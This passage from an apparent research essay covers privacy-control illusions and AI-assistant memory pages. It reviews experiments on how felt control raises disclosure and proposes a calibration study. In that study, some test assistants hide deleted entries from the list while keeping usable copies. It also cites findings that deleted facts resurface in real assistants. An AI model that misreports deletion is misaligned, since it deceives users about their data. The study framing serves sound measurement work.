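Brandimarte and colleagues found no sign that students made less effort because fewer people would read their answers. The gap between the two groups was widest for intrusive questions, and both groups wrote similar amounts in answer to questions about their courses.

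In a second experiment, with 200 students, the researchers also varied who could see the site. Some participants learned that only students would have access, and others that teaching staff would too. When publication was uncertain, adding staff made students clearly less willing to answer intrusive questions. When publication was certain, it made much less difference. (The paper's statistics for this last comparison don't match each other, so its exact size is unclear.)

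Students reported more concern about privacy when a random half of the profiles would go to students only than when all of them would go to students and staff, even though the first arrangement exposed them less. Brandimarte and colleagues suggest that people focus on whether they control the release of information and pay less attention to who can get it and how they will use it. They draw the same conclusion from a third experiment, which gave participants more control instead of less.

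An assistant's memory page could shift attention in this way. Deleting an entry is a visible act that the user performs, whereas a human reviewer reading a flagged chat is out of sight. If the page encourages people to tell the assistant more, the extra disclosures can outweigh the protection. Students who were certain of publication answered about 31% more of the intrusive questions (80.8 ÷ 61.5 ≈ 1.31). If a memory page had an equally large effect, it would have to reduce the chance of each fact leaking by about 24% just to leave users no worse off:

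1 − (1 ÷ 1.31) ≈ 24%

The experiments don't show that memory pages have this effect, because they had no delete button and reduced people's control in an unusual way, through a random draw. Some students may just have disliked the uncertainty, although participants in the second experiment did report feeling less in control. Disclosing more can also help people. A wheelchair user who mentions the wheelchair gets better suggestions for a day out, and the page is useful to them if the assistant deletes what they later ask it to delete.

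Other researchers also suspect that design can produce unearned trust. Acquisti, Adjerid and Brandimarte (2013), in *Gone in 15 Seconds*, warn that simple framing or a distraction can cancel the effect of a privacy notice. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, argue that people's trust in chatbots often comes from how designers shape the interaction rather than from any demonstration that the system is trustworthy.

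The second explanation has better experimental support because Brandimarte and colleagues directly varied how much control people had and recorded what they disclosed. The first fits people whose fears were exaggerated, but nobody knows how many such people there are. Both could be true of the same dashboard, which might correct one person's fear of secret recordings and make another person careless about what they type.

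### What the studies measured

A person's feelings about a company, their plans and their actions can all differ. The studies above rely mostly on the first two:

| Study | What people provided | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Farke and colleagues on My Activity | Ratings of concern and benefit, and plans | People saw their own records |
| Farke and colleagues on advertising labels | Ratings of concern and benefit | People labelled their records, then saw Google's labels |
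| Sharma and Mondal | Comfort with real recordings, and plans | Which recordings people saw |
| Chen and colleagues | Interview answers | People learned what ChatGPT remembered |
| Visible-memory pilot in ACM's proceedings | Ratings of the chatbot | Whether the chatbot had memory and whether people could see it |
| Taheri and colleagues | Interview answers | Nothing |
| Brandimarte and colleagues | Answers to intrusive questions, and ratings | Certainty of publication and size of the audience |

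People's stated plans are weak evidence of what they will do. Farke and colleagues didn't check whether the 57 people who intended to change a setting ever did, and they warn that participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. When asked which setting they would change, 75 people named one, including some who had just said they didn't plan to change any. Others expected to forget, and one participant who doubted they would return said they had better things to do with their time.

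Inaction is also hard to interpret, because it could reflect high trust or none. A person who leaves their history alone may have looked at it and judged it harmless, or may think that Google will collect the data whatever they do. Half of the My Activity participants had no strategy for limiting what Google collected. Some of them didn't mind the collection, while others had given up trying to limit it.

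Questions about trust have a related weakness. The questionnaire in *What should AI forget?* rightly asked people whether they trusted the system to manage memory "as described", but nobody compared their answers with how the system actually managed it.

None of these studies varied whether deletion worked. Participants either used a system that behaved the same way for everyone or talked about products whose behavior nobody checked. The studies can therefore show that a screen changes how much people trust a system, but not whether that trust is warranted.

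### An experiment that would measure calibration

Measuring calibration requires researchers to vary the screen and the system's real conduct separately. They could build one test assistant with three screens:

- a delete button only
- the button with a full list of memories and a receipt
- the list and receipt with the result of an outside check, which reports any copy it finds

Half of the people using each screen would get a version that erases what they delete. The other half would get a version that removes the entry from the list but keeps a copy the assistant can still use. The researchers would assign people to these six groups at random.

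1. **Start with mild personal facts.** Participants use the assistant for everyday tasks for a week and tell it true but harmless things, such as a favourite restaurant. Invented facts would be safer, but people have no reason to protect them.
2. **Ask what they expect.** Before anyone sees a memory page, each person guesses how many facts the assistant has stored and on which subjects.
3. **Have them delete some facts.** The researchers check the storage, so they know what remains.
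4. **Ask for a probability.** "How likely is it that the assistant can still use this fact?" has a right answer, unlike "How much do you trust this assistant?" A small payment for accuracy would discourage people from giving the polite answer.
5. **Watch what they do next.** The assistant asks some optional personal questions, as in the campus experiments. The researchers record how many each person answers, whether they check the list again and whether they switch to a temporary chat.
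6. **Repeat after two weeks of use.** By then, the faulty version may have mentioned a deleted fact, so the researchers can see whether people noticed and became more careful.

Participants would have to agree in advance that some versions might not delete everything. That warning could make them more suspicious than ordinary users, but all six groups would receive it. At the end, the researchers would explain the faulty version and erase all the data.

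To score an answer, let *p* be the probability a person gives that the fact is gone, and let *o* be 1 if it is gone and 0 if it isn't. The error is:

(*p* − *o*)²

Someone who is 90% sure that the fact is gone has a squared error of 0.01 if they are right and 0.81 if they are wrong. A screen that makes everyone more confident that the fact is gone therefore reduces the error with the working version and increases it with the faulty one. Only a screen that helps people tell the versions apart can reduce the error with both.

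The main comparison is between people's confidence in the working version and in the faulty one. If the list and receipt raise confidence equally in both, they reassure people without helping them tell which version works. If people also answer more personal questions when using the faulty version with the full list than with only a button, the list has lowered their caution and left them more exposed.

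The guesses in step 2 would help separate the two explanations for the drop in concern. If the list corrects false beliefs, people who overestimated what the assistant had stored should become less worried after seeing it, and people who underestimated should become more worried. If a display of control is enough to reassure people, both groups should become less worried.

This experiment would need more participants than most of the existing studies had. Suppose people's confidence varies with a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, and the researchers want to detect whether one screen produces a gap 15 points wider than another. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of people in each group is:

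*n* = (2.8 × 2 × 25 ÷ 15)² ≈ 87

Six groups would require about 520 people, and more to allow for those who drop out.

A cheaper study could use existing products. FORGETMENOT found large differences between assistants in how often deleted facts came back within two days. Researchers could repeat those tests and, in the same month, ask each assistant's users how likely they think it is that a deleted fact is gone. If users are just as confident in the assistants where deleted facts come back most often, their trust doesn't depend on how well the assistants delete data. But people choose their own assistants, and they may have formed an opinion of Google or OpenAI long before they opened a memory page, so this comparison couldn't show how any particular screen affected their trust.
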